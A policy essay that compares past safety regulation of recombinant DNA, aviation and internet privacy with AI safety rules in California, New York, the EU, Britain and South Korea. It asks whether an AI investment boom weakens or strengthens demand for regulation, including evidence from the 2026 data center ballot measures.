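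Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none. As with AI, much of the argument was about federal pre-emption. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated public hearings in the summer of 1976 and later passed its own law, and scientists worried about a patchwork of local rules. A House bill would have overridden local rules unless a local government got permission to set stricter ones. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research, but withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977, after scientists and universities campaigned against it and presented new evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

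Very few shareholders had anything to lose at the time. Genentech, the best-known of the new genetic engineering companies, was a year old and privately owned. It went public on October 14, 1980, at $35 a share. The price reached $88 within an hour and closed at about $71, valuing the company at roughly half a billion dollars. The bills had failed about two years earlier, and the NIH had relaxed its main restrictions on *E. coli* experiments in January 1979, so a share boom that began in 1980 cannot have caused either decision.

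Expected profits could still have influenced them. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, an account by critics of the research, reports that General Electric already held three patents when Congress was drafting its bills, and that Stanford and the University of California had applied for others. Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in *Molecular Politics* that commercial pressure and fear of foreign competition did much to bring the controls down. She says scientists remained uncertain about the hazards throughout, so the evidence alone could not have determined any particular policy.

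Wright's best evidence is a comparison with Britain. The British advisory committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 its policy differed from American policy. After 1978, worries about international competitiveness outweighed the unions' reservations, and British policy moved closer to American policy again. If new scientific findings were the only cause of these changes, the unions' presence should have made little difference.

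The National Library of Medicine gives a simpler explanation, that the NIH eased the rules after *E. coli* experiments had caused no harm. That record alone would have been a weak reason, because the guidelines had been in force for only two and a half years. By the formula given earlier for revising estimates, someone who started with a 10% yearly risk and gave that estimate the weight of ten years' evidence would have lowered it only to 8%. But researchers also had direct evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and specialists who met in 1977 thought it very unlikely that anyone could accidentally turn it into an epidemic germ.

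That evidence is a good reason for the January 1979 changes, which mainly concerned *E. coli*, but a weaker one for easing controls on less familiar organisms. Wright's account is more convincing for the early 1980s, when companies wanted to grow altered bacteria in large tanks. In the decades since, the research has produced no new epidemic, so the relaxation seems to have been safe, but officials could not have been sure of that then.

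The Cambridge law gives some reason to doubt that regulation drives investment away. The city kept the law, and the biotechnology company Biogen still opened there in 1982. Cambridge became one of the world's largest centers of the industry. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave companies a strong reason to stay, and companies may have preferred a clear local rule to the risk of another public fight.

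### Airlines that wanted licenses

In the early 1920s, almost anyone in the United States could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it. The federal government did not license pilots or inspect aircraft. Fatal crashes were common, newspapers reported them prominently, and many people decided flying was a stunt. Manufacturers and would-be airlines concluded they could not attract passengers, insurance or investment until the government set safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, remarked that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it.

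Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, after several years of failed bills. The act required pilots to have licenses and aircraft to pass inspections, and it gave the Commerce Department power to make traffic rules. This licensing system was far stricter than the voluntary testing that President Trump accepted for AI a century later.

The industry had other motives besides fear of accidents. Established manufacturers were competing with cheap surplus planes, many of which could not meet the new standards. The act also made the government responsible for funding beacons and other navigation aids, which the industry badly needed. AI developers would likewise find licensing more attractive if the government provided something they needed, such as free electricity, in the same law.

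The law also came before the boom. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926, the year the act passed. Investors rushed to buy aviation shares after Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in May 1927, and American factories went from building about 1,200 aircraft in 1926 to about 6,200 in 1929. Aviation is therefore evidence that an industry can want strict rules, but not that a government would impose them when share prices are already high.

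Once the rules existed, the industry was less interested in frank information about accidents. The Commerce Department's aviation branch, which was supposed to both promote and regulate flying, published statistics but kept its findings on individual crashes confidential for several years. This secrecy became hard to defend in March 1931, when a wooden-winged Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas and killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. A few weeks later, the department temporarily grounded planes of the same type. Further crashes led Congress to create a more independent authority in 1938 and the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958.

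### Privacy on the early internet

In the late 1990s, websites were collecting large amounts of information about their visitors, and the Clinton administration mostly relied on companies to regulate themselves. Congress passed an online privacy law for children under 13 in 1998, but the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, told Congress in 1999 that a general online privacy law was not yet needed.

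In May 2000 the FTC changed its position and, by three votes to two, asked Congress for a law setting basic privacy standards. It had surveyed busy commercial websites to check whether they told visitors what data they collected, offered a choice about its use, let people see their own data and kept it secure. Only 20% of the sites in its random sample did all four even partly, and 42% of the most popular sites did. Without a new law, the FTC could mainly punish companies that broke their own promises, so a website that made no promises faced little risk of punishment.

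The FTC asked Congress for a privacy law two months after the Nasdaq peaked, when the index had already lost about a third of its value. Congress did not act before the election, and the next administration appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris. In October 2001 Muris said that the agency would enforce existing laws more vigorously instead of seeking a new one. A Senate committee approved a privacy bill in May 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. Twenty-five years after the request, Congress still had not passed a general privacy law, though California and other states had passed their own.

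Industry groups argued that regulation would be expensive. In a 2001 study for one of these groups, the economist Robert Hahn estimated that compliance could cost up to $36 billion, several times the roughly $8 billion that American companies spent on internet advertising in 2000. But the bill failed while technology shares were falling sharply, so the boom can explain the FTC's early patience better than it can explain the bill's failure. That failure probably had more to do with a new administration that disliked regulation and with the September 11 attacks, which turned attention to security.

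The FTC also tried to persuade companies that privacy rules were good for business. Its report cited a forecast that worries about privacy could cost online shops as much as $18 billion in sales by 2002, compared with projected sales of $40 billion. Congress passed no law, yet online retail sales in 2002 were about $45 billion, according to official figures. Better privacy might have raised sales further, but shops had little reason to think they needed a law to grow.

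### Whether the danger threatened sales

The table compares the cases on the same points, with the two railway disputes on separate lines.

| Case | Who wanted the rule | Money at stake | What the government did | What changed it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of railway routes, 1844–45 | Gladstone's committee | Very large; investment reached £44 million in 1847 | Ended the reviews after eleven months | New commissioners from 1846 to 1851 |
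| Railway brakes, 1877–89 | Inspectors and some MPs | Large, in an established industry | Urged companies to act | The Armagh accident |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975–80 | Scientists, then some cities and members of Congress | Little before 1980, but growing hopes | Issued guidelines but passed no law | Reassuring evidence and commercial pressure |
| Aviation, 1926 | Manufacturers, airlines and Hoover | Little until 1927 | Required licenses and inspections | Crashes, which led to stronger agencies |
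| Internet privacy, 2000–02 | Most FTC commissioners and consumer groups | Large, but falling | Passed no general law | State laws |

Aviation and recombinant DNA both involved little money when Congress considered laws for them, yet it passed a strict law for aviation and none for DNA, so the amount of money at stake does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The clearest difference is that people who feared crashes refused to buy airline tickets, which hurt the industry's sales. Recombinant DNA had hardly any products to sell, so fear that a laboratory might release a germ had little effect on sales.

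A company gains from a safety rule when the sales it brings back are worth more than the rule costs:

f × V > c

V is the company's yearly revenue minus the cost of serving customers, f is the fraction by which V would grow if the rule reassured more people enough to buy, and c is the yearly cost of the rule. If V is 100 and c is 3, the rule has to raise V by more than 3% for the company to gain. For airlines in 1926, f was probably very large because most of their potential customers were staying away.

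For f to be large, customers must know about the danger, expect it to affect them and be able to do without the product. Victorian rail passengers knew that trains crashed, but on many routes they had no good alternative, so companies could keep old brakes without losing much business. Internet users could avoid a website, but they rarely saw what it did with their data. The rule must also do something a company cannot do alone. An airline with careful pilots still lost customers when a stunt flyer crashed, because the public did not distinguish between airlines and stunt flyers.

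Differences within single cases support this explanation. The railway law of 1889 protected passengers, who bought tickets, but did not cover the couplings that killed workers. Online shoppers in 2000 worried about both credit card theft and privacy, and theft was a direct reason not to buy. Federal law had limited a cardholder's liability for fraud to $50 since 1970, and card companies were offering even better protection. Shops benefited from the liability limit, but many internet companies opposed a rule on the use of personal data.

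Five disputes are too few to establish a general law, especially when the explanation was drawn from those same disputes. The difference in the railway comparison may have another cause, since the Armagh accident killed many children in one afternoon while railway workers died one at a time. None of the five disputes involves an industry that asked for strict rules during a boom and got them. The explanation is useful mainly because it predicts that companies will treat different AI dangers differently.

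### Everyday failures and catastrophic ones

Many everyday AI failures harm the customer. A business that uses an AI model to answer clients or write software may lose money when the model invents a fact or deletes a file. The business can usually see the damage, and it can switch to another developer or stop using AI. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, business leaders reported slow adoption, which suggests that developers' lost sales could be large. For failures like these, AI resembles aviation, and developers have reason to accept testing standards, as some already say they do.

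AI developers may not need a law to win customers' trust, however. Customers can try a model on their own work before paying for it, while an airline passenger in 1926 could hardly test a plane before buying a ticket. Developers can also compete on reliability or buy private certification. Government standards would help most where customers cannot check a model themselves, or where one developer's failures make people distrust all the others. Some everyday harms also fall on people who aren't customers, such as the targets of AI-written scams. Their position is much like that of the railway workers, because they cannot punish the developer by refusing to buy.

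An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no say in buying the AI involved. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, people who had never used it would be in as much danger as its customers, so a company that cancelled its AI subscription would lose a useful tool and be no safer. Most Americans are worried about AI, yet AI companies' revenue has kept growing quickly. Fear of a catastrophe therefore does little to reduce sales before one happens, and in this respect AI is more like recombinant DNA than aviation.

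The owners of an AI company would still lose money in a catastrophe, but no more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a disaster caused by its model would destroy the company and cost the rest of the world $10 trillion. A rule that lowers the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5% would save the owners $2.5 billion on average and everyone else $50 billion. If complying costs the company $5 billion, the owners lose $2.5 billion on average, even though the rule saves everyone else ten times what it costs the company.

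A boom raises the amount of money at stake in this conflict. If the company's value triples, its owners have three times as much to lose in a disaster, but a rule that delays its profits also costs them three times as much, so their preference may not change.

AI-assisted cyberattacks fall between everyday failures and catastrophes. Banks and large companies buy AI models and are also likely targets for criminals who use them. They know about the danger, have money to lose and have access to officials, which laboratory neighbors in the 1970s and railway workers in the 1880s mostly lacked. The danger of cyberattacks also prompted the voluntary testing that Trump approved after Claude Mythos appeared. An epidemic or a model that escaped human control would harm the same companies, but they have seen no comparable demonstration to convince them to pay for protection now.

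## Do US states and other countries respond in the same way?

If AI wealth makes governments reluctant to adopt safety rules, the governments with the most AI wealth should have the weakest rules, other things equal. California has more to lose than New York or any other state, because it hosts the leading AI companies and taxes their employees' stock gains. The European Union and the United Kingdom have few large AI companies, while South Korea makes many of the memory chips that data centers need. All five governments considered rules for frontier models between 2023 and 2026.

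### California's tax revenue

Large technology companies pay many employees partly in shares. When an employee receives shares the company promised earlier, California taxes the shares' value on that day as ordinary pay. The company usually sells some of the shares at once to pay the tax. If the share price has doubled since the promise, the tax roughly doubles too.

The Legislative Analyst's Office gives California's legislature nonpartisan budget advice. In December 2026 it estimated in *California Economy and Taxes* that the state collects about $14 billion a year in income tax from stock pay at ten large technology companies. That is about 13% of the income tax the state collects from paychecks, and it accounts for nearly 40% of the growth in those collections in 2026. A year earlier, the office had put the figure at about $10 billion, or 10%.

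The new estimate leaves out Anthropic. Condon and Ortutay (2026) report in *Anthropic IPO breaks record as shares surge 17%* that the company listed its shares in November 2026 and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Dobler (2026) estimates in *Anthropic-IPO* that the extra tax from the listing is about $1 billion. The state had hoped for more from such listings. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* that some employees had already paid tax on their shares or sold them privately, and wealthy owners can borrow against shares instead of selling them.

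Governor Gavin Newsom built this revenue into the state's spending plans. In January 2026 he proposed a budget that assumed about $36 billion more revenue than the Legislative Analyst's Office had forecast, according to CapRadio's *California's budget projections rely heavily on a continued AI boom* (2026). His estimate did not allow for a market downturn. The budget he signed in June relied on AI revenue to delay cuts to health services, as Yu (2026) reports in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*.

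In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published in November, California's Legislative Analyst's Office concluded that the boom "appears to be a speculative bubble" and forecast a deficit of $2 billion for 2027–28. Yu reports that the office expects the deficit to grow to $15 billion a year later, or to $35 billion if the market crashes in 2027. According to the office, state revenue fell 18% in 2001–02, 17% in 2008–09 and 21% in 2022–23, each time soon after a boom had pushed it above expectations.

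A safety rule would cost California far less than a crash that adds $20 billion to the deficit. The delay formula gives a 2.4% fall in share prices for a compulsory 90-day wait, which would reduce the state's $14 billion in tax on stock pay by about $340 million. A one-year pause would reduce it by $1.3 billion, and a disclosure rule that lowered prices by 0.1% would reduce it by about $14 million, in a budget of roughly $250 billion. Taxes on investors' profits would also fall, and by a larger percentage than prices. With a 90-day wait, someone who bought a share at $50 and could have sold it at $100 would lose 2.4% of the price but 4.8% of the taxable profit.

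California's finances therefore give a governor a strong reason to fear a crash but only a weak reason to refuse a mild safety rule, unless the governor thinks the rule might set off a crash.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed a different AI safety bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The table compares the two bills. It uses the text of SB 1047 in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and an analysis of SB 53 for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

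| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ calculations to train, with fuller duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Before release | Test the model and add safeguards | Publish a report, including any risk assessments by large developers |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
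| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offense | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and show that they posed no "unreasonable" risk, which is a vague standard. SB 53, a disclosure law, requires a large developer to publish its own safety plan and follow it, but the state does not set a standard the plan must meet.

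Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that California needed to understand the evidence better before choosing a rule. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but did not mention tax revenue, jobs or share prices.

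Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, does not explain why he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and places most of its duties on the largest companies. The bills differ much more in how much they would have restricted developers, since only SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market. Newsom explained that he had since received a report from experts he appointed. In *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the report a roadmap for regulating AI "prudently and proactively" and added that California should act because the federal government had not. The report did recommend disclosure and incident reporting, so he was following its advice, but he had commissioned it after vetoing the stricter bill.

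Newsom used the boom to support both decisions. In the veto message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) repeated the figure and added that Google, Apple and Nvidia had each passed $3 trillion in value. He evidently thought a disclosure law would not harm the industry.

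Companies had worked to weaken SB 53. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators satisfied opponents by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade associations opposed it or asked for more changes. According to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, some of the industry's largest companies still spent millions of dollars on a late campaign against it.

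Legislators also amended SB 53 to exclude any loss in the value of shares from the damage that counts toward a catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Without the amendment, a cyberattack by an AI model might have counted as a catastrophe simply because the victim's shares lost over $1 billion in value.

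Trade groups had warned that SB 1047 would drive the industry away. The head of the state's chamber of commerce said the bill would have put California's place as the global center of innovation "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024). But both bills also covered companies based elsewhere, so moving its headquarters to Texas might not have exempted a developer. The state would still have lost income tax if the employees moved too, so the warning had some merit even if few companies would have left.

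California adopted its first frontier safety law in September 2025, even though AI-linked shares were worth more than a year earlier. This does not refute the central claim, because the law was much milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed. A governor might refuse strict rules and accept mild ones in a boom of any size. Newsom never decided on the same bill at two different levels of AI wealth, so we can't tell whether the boom changed his answer. Many people also expected him to run for president, which gave him reasons unrelated to the state's budget to avoid angering rich donors.

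### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

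A person familiar with the talks told Axios in December 2025 that Hochul's draft removed the ban on risky releases, the requirement for detailed safety standards and the duty to report security incidents. Legislators won some of this back. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Hochul had wanted California's 15 days. But City & State (2025) describes the result as essentially a rewrite based on California's law, with a few additions to strengthen it.

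Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, and signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments reduced the maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation would cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation up to $3 million instead of $30 million. They also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York went further than California in a few areas, including oversight and disclosure of developers' ownership. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

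New York has a smaller AI industry than California. It had 5.8% of American job advertisements for AI work in 2024, compared with California's 15.7%, according to figures from Newsom's office. The central claim implies that New York should accept a stricter law than California did, and its law is stricter, but only slightly. New York's budget also depends on the stock market through taxes on Wall Street pay, so the state is more exposed to a crash than its share of AI jobs suggests.

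Lobbying and convenience explain Hochul's changes better than dependence on AI companies does. eWeek reports that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pressed for a weaker bill. Once California had a law, companies could also argue that a second set of rules would add paperwork without making anyone safer. They could make this argument just as well in a state with no AI industry. If the boom weakened California's law, then through this argument it also weakened New York's.

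### The European Union delays some duties

The European Union has much less AI wealth to protect. In a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi wrote that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Mistral, the leading European developer of frontier models, was worth €11.7 billion in September 2025. The largest AI-linked company in the EU is the chip-equipment maker ASML, which sells most of its machines outside Europe.

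The EU also has the strictest law of the five governments. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or order it to withdraw a model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the largest fine under SB 53.

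The EU has nevertheless retreated from other parts of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. Negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed in May 2026 on new starting dates for three sets of duties:

- for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, December 2027 instead of August 2026;
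- for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, August 2028 instead of August 2027;
- for marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it, December 2026 instead of August 2026, but only for systems already on sale.

The delay did not cover the duties for frontier models. In late 2026, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to test a dangerous model, while a company that uses AI to reject job applicants has another year before the high-risk duties apply. Most of Europe's retreat was therefore from rules other than safety regulation.

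Supporters of the delay argued that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk duties, and that some countries had not yet chosen an authority to enforce them. They also argued that Europe was falling behind economically. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act, but the Commission refused. In September, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk duties, and two months later the Commission proposed one in a package it said would make European companies more competitive. The American government had also spent the year criticizing European technology rules and threatening tariffs over them.

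The practical argument best explains which duties the EU delayed. The company leaders had wanted a pause for frontier models too, but developers of those models already had a code of practice to follow, so missing standards did not justify a delay for them. The economic argument helps explain why the EU chose a long delay over a faster effort to finish the standards, and why the Commission changed its mind within five months. Europe had little AI wealth to protect, and its officials worried that it would never gain much.

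### Britain postpones its bill

The British government led other governments in making the dangers of frontier AI models a subject for diplomacy. In November 2023 it held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that such models could cause catastrophic harm. It also set up an institute to test models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, so developers gave the institute access voluntarily.

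The Labour Party promised to go further in its 2024 election manifesto, which proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won, its government included the idea in its legislative plans that July. Then its priorities shifted. In January 2025 it published a plan to attract data centers and make Britain a leader in AI. In February both Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. That month the British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill by at least another year.

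Three months later, during a state visit by President Trump, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The government might have found these promises harder to get if it had just passed strict rules for the companies. Newspapers had already reported that ministers wanted to avoid a clash with the Trump administration over the bill.

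There is no direct evidence that ministers delayed the bill in exchange for the investment. They said they wanted to write a broader bill that also dealt with a dispute over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work. If investment did influence them, it must have been investment they hoped for, because they delayed the bill before the companies announced their plans. Friendlier policy also did not guarantee good relations. In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology agreement that accompanied the investment, because of disagreements about other parts of trade policy.

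Britain still tests frontier models, and its institute has more experience of this than most governments. But developers can refuse the tests, as they can under Trump's order of June 2026.

### South Korea's new law and its chip boom

South Korea may be more exposed to the AI boom than any country except the United States and Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the advanced memory used with AI chips and together account for a large part of the Korean stock market. The main share index, the Kospi, rose by about three-quarters in 2025. President Lee Jae-myung had promised during his 2025 campaign to lift the index to 5,000, which made the stock market a political test for him.

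South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, the same day the Kospi stock index first touched 5,000. The act requires developers of the models that take the most computing power to train to assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. Other companies have to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

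The order of events fits the central claim. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, when the Kospi was around 2,400, and the government announced the grace period in 2025, after shares had begun to climb. But officials are unlikely to have been worried about Samsung's shareholders. A $20,000 fine is too small to affect any large company, and the act regulates companies that develop or offer AI, not those that make memory chips. The main complaints came from small AI companies, which said they had too little time to prepare.

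South Korea has much AI-linked wealth, but a Korean safety rule would destroy almost none of it. SK Hynix sells most of its AI memory to American customers, so an American rule that slowed the training of models would hurt it much more than a Korean one would. The fall in Korean shares on September 14 suggests as much. A government can therefore depend heavily on the boom and still have little financial reason to refuse safety rules at home, though it would have a reason to oppose them abroad.

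### Five governments compared

The table sets out the five governments roughly in order of exposure.

| Government | Exposure to the boom | Rules adopted for frontier models | Rules delayed, weakened or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Very high: AI headquarters and about $14 billion a year in tax on stock pay | Disclosure, with fines up to $1 million | Required testing, audits and shutdown, vetoed in 2024 |
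| South Korea | Very high, through memory chips | Risk assessment and reduction, with fines up to about $20,000 | All fines, for at least a year |
| New York | Moderate, partly through Wall Street | Disclosure, with fines up to $3 million, from 2027 | Fines up to $30 million and, reportedly, a ban on risky releases |
| United Kingdom | Low, but seeking American investment | Voluntary testing | A bill with binding rules, promised in 2024 |
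| European Union | Low, apart from ASML | Required testing and risk reduction, with fines up to 3% of revenue | Duties on high-risk uses, until 2027 and 2028 |

If exposure decided how strict the rules are, they would get stricter from the top of the table to the bottom. The European Union fits this pattern, as does New York, whose law is a little stricter than California's. Britain is the clear exception, because its exposure is about as low as the EU's but its rules are the weakest of the five. An obvious difference is that the EU's governments and Parliament had agreed on rules for frontier models by December 2023, before most of the rise in AI spending, and would have had to agree again to remove them. Britain had no such law when its ministers began to court investors. None of the five governments has repealed a frontier safety law, which suggests that a boom may make it harder to pass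 new rules than to keep old ones.

Five cases are too few to settle whether a government's exposure to AI wealth affects how strictly it regulates. Five governments can be ranked in 120 ways, so even a perfect match between exposure and strictness would be only moderately strong evidence, and the actual match is poor. The cases also aren't independent, because New York copied California, Britain was watching US policy, and the EU was negotiating with the United States over trade. The governments also differ in legal tradition, in which parties hold power and in how much the public trusts regulators, and any of these could matter more than the value of AI companies. The comparison can rule out the simple idea that a government's AI wealth determines its rules, but it can't show whether that wealth has a smaller effect.

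Europe and Britain also suggest that the fear of missing a boom can discourage regulation much as having one does. Officials can fear losing data centers that no one has yet agreed to build. A government with almost no AI industry may therefore be as cautious about regulating as California. If so, comparing governments by their current AI wealth will understate the boom's influence, because governments with little AI wealth are also holding back from regulation.

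This explanation needs a separate test because it lets both rich and poor governments count as evidence for the central claim. One test would be to follow governments that compete for a large AI project and lose. If the hope of investment discouraged them from regulating, they should become more willing to regulate once the company has chosen to build elsewhere.

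## Can a boom increase the demand for safety rules?

An AI investment boom could increase the demand for regulation, although much of that demand may not be for safety rules. The investment pays for data centers that anger nearby residents and for models that alarm officials. It has also made a few developers rich enough to accept rules that smaller competitors might not be able to afford.

### Voters who turned investment away

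In the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures and found that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, later counted 47 measures and found the same single exception, in Harwood, North Dakota. About 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes favored restrictions.

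| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedures that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions on large data centers and passed with 87%.

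Two local votes in Ohio are evidence against a simple version of structural dependence. Lindblom's argument assumes that voters punish officials who drive investment away. In Wilmington, about 80% of voters overturned four rezonings that their city council had passed to attract a data center. In Ashville, a similar majority overturned the village's deal for two data centers and a gas plant.

One reason people oppose data centers is that the neighbors pay many of the costs, while most of the profits go to shareholders elsewhere. Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bills. As construction speeds up, more people live near a site, so the boom adds to the opposition.

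Measures like these probably reach the ballot mainly where residents are already worried, so the results exaggerate how strongly the whole country feels. But in CBS News's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community, including 62% of Republicans. Opposition is weaker when the data center is farther away. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, 65% opposed data centers in their own town, 52% opposed them in the state and 40% opposed them nationally.

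### Did supporting data centers cost politicians their seats?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that members of Congress who favored faster AI development were the most likely to lose. The magazine had rated every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). By the morning after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost their seats, and 13 of them were boosters. Two of the five defeated Republican senators were also boosters, although the article gives this share as 60%.

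The finding is weak evidence that voters punished these members for their views on AI. Democrats won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff 2026). In such an election nearly all the losers are Republicans, so any view common among Republicans will be common among the losers. If 80% of Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. A better test would compare boosters and skeptics in the same party and in similar districts.

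Newsweek's ratings also suggest that safety was not the issue. The two parties' average scores were close on AI safety and on regulation, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Polls differ on how many votes the issue changed, largely because they ask about it in different ways. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers had played at least a major part in how they voted for Congress. In an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling company TrueDot.ai, only 3% named data centers as their most important issue. In an experiment within that survey, half the sample were asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. Lundry concludes that data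 centers were a real issue but not the main one, which seems right.

Politicians may still have learned that attacking data centers is politically safe. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who lost his seat in 2024, returned to the Senate after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, as much as the industry group Leading the Future had raised by August. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

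### From electricity bills to model testing

The winning candidates mostly promised to limit data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centers. Two of the promises made in Texas would not require anyone to test an AI model. According to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a pause in approvals, and the incoming senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a sales tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion.

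Governments and companies could satisfy much of this anger without regulating models. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% named electricity bills and 15% named harm from AI. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide pauses softens if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a survey in which support for banning a data center fell by 19 points when the alternative was to build it with mandatory safeguards. A legislature could pass a law on electricity prices and tell voters it had regulated AI without placing any new limits on developers.

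However, support for safety rules may not depend on anger over bills, because it seems to exist already. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports on an October survey by the University of Southern California that asked 2,980 Americans separately about regulating AI and regulating data centers. In the survey, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78% thought the same of data centers. The two figures were nearly equal within each party, at 86% and 88% for Democrats and 68% and 69% for Republicans.

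These similar answers could mean that people distrust technology companies and want more regulation of whatever those companies do. In the same survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centers. But an AP-NORC poll suggests that worry about AI itself is a separate concern. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while the parties differed sharply over environmental harm (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). If worry about control came only from the data-center dispute, we would expect a similar partisan gap on both issues.

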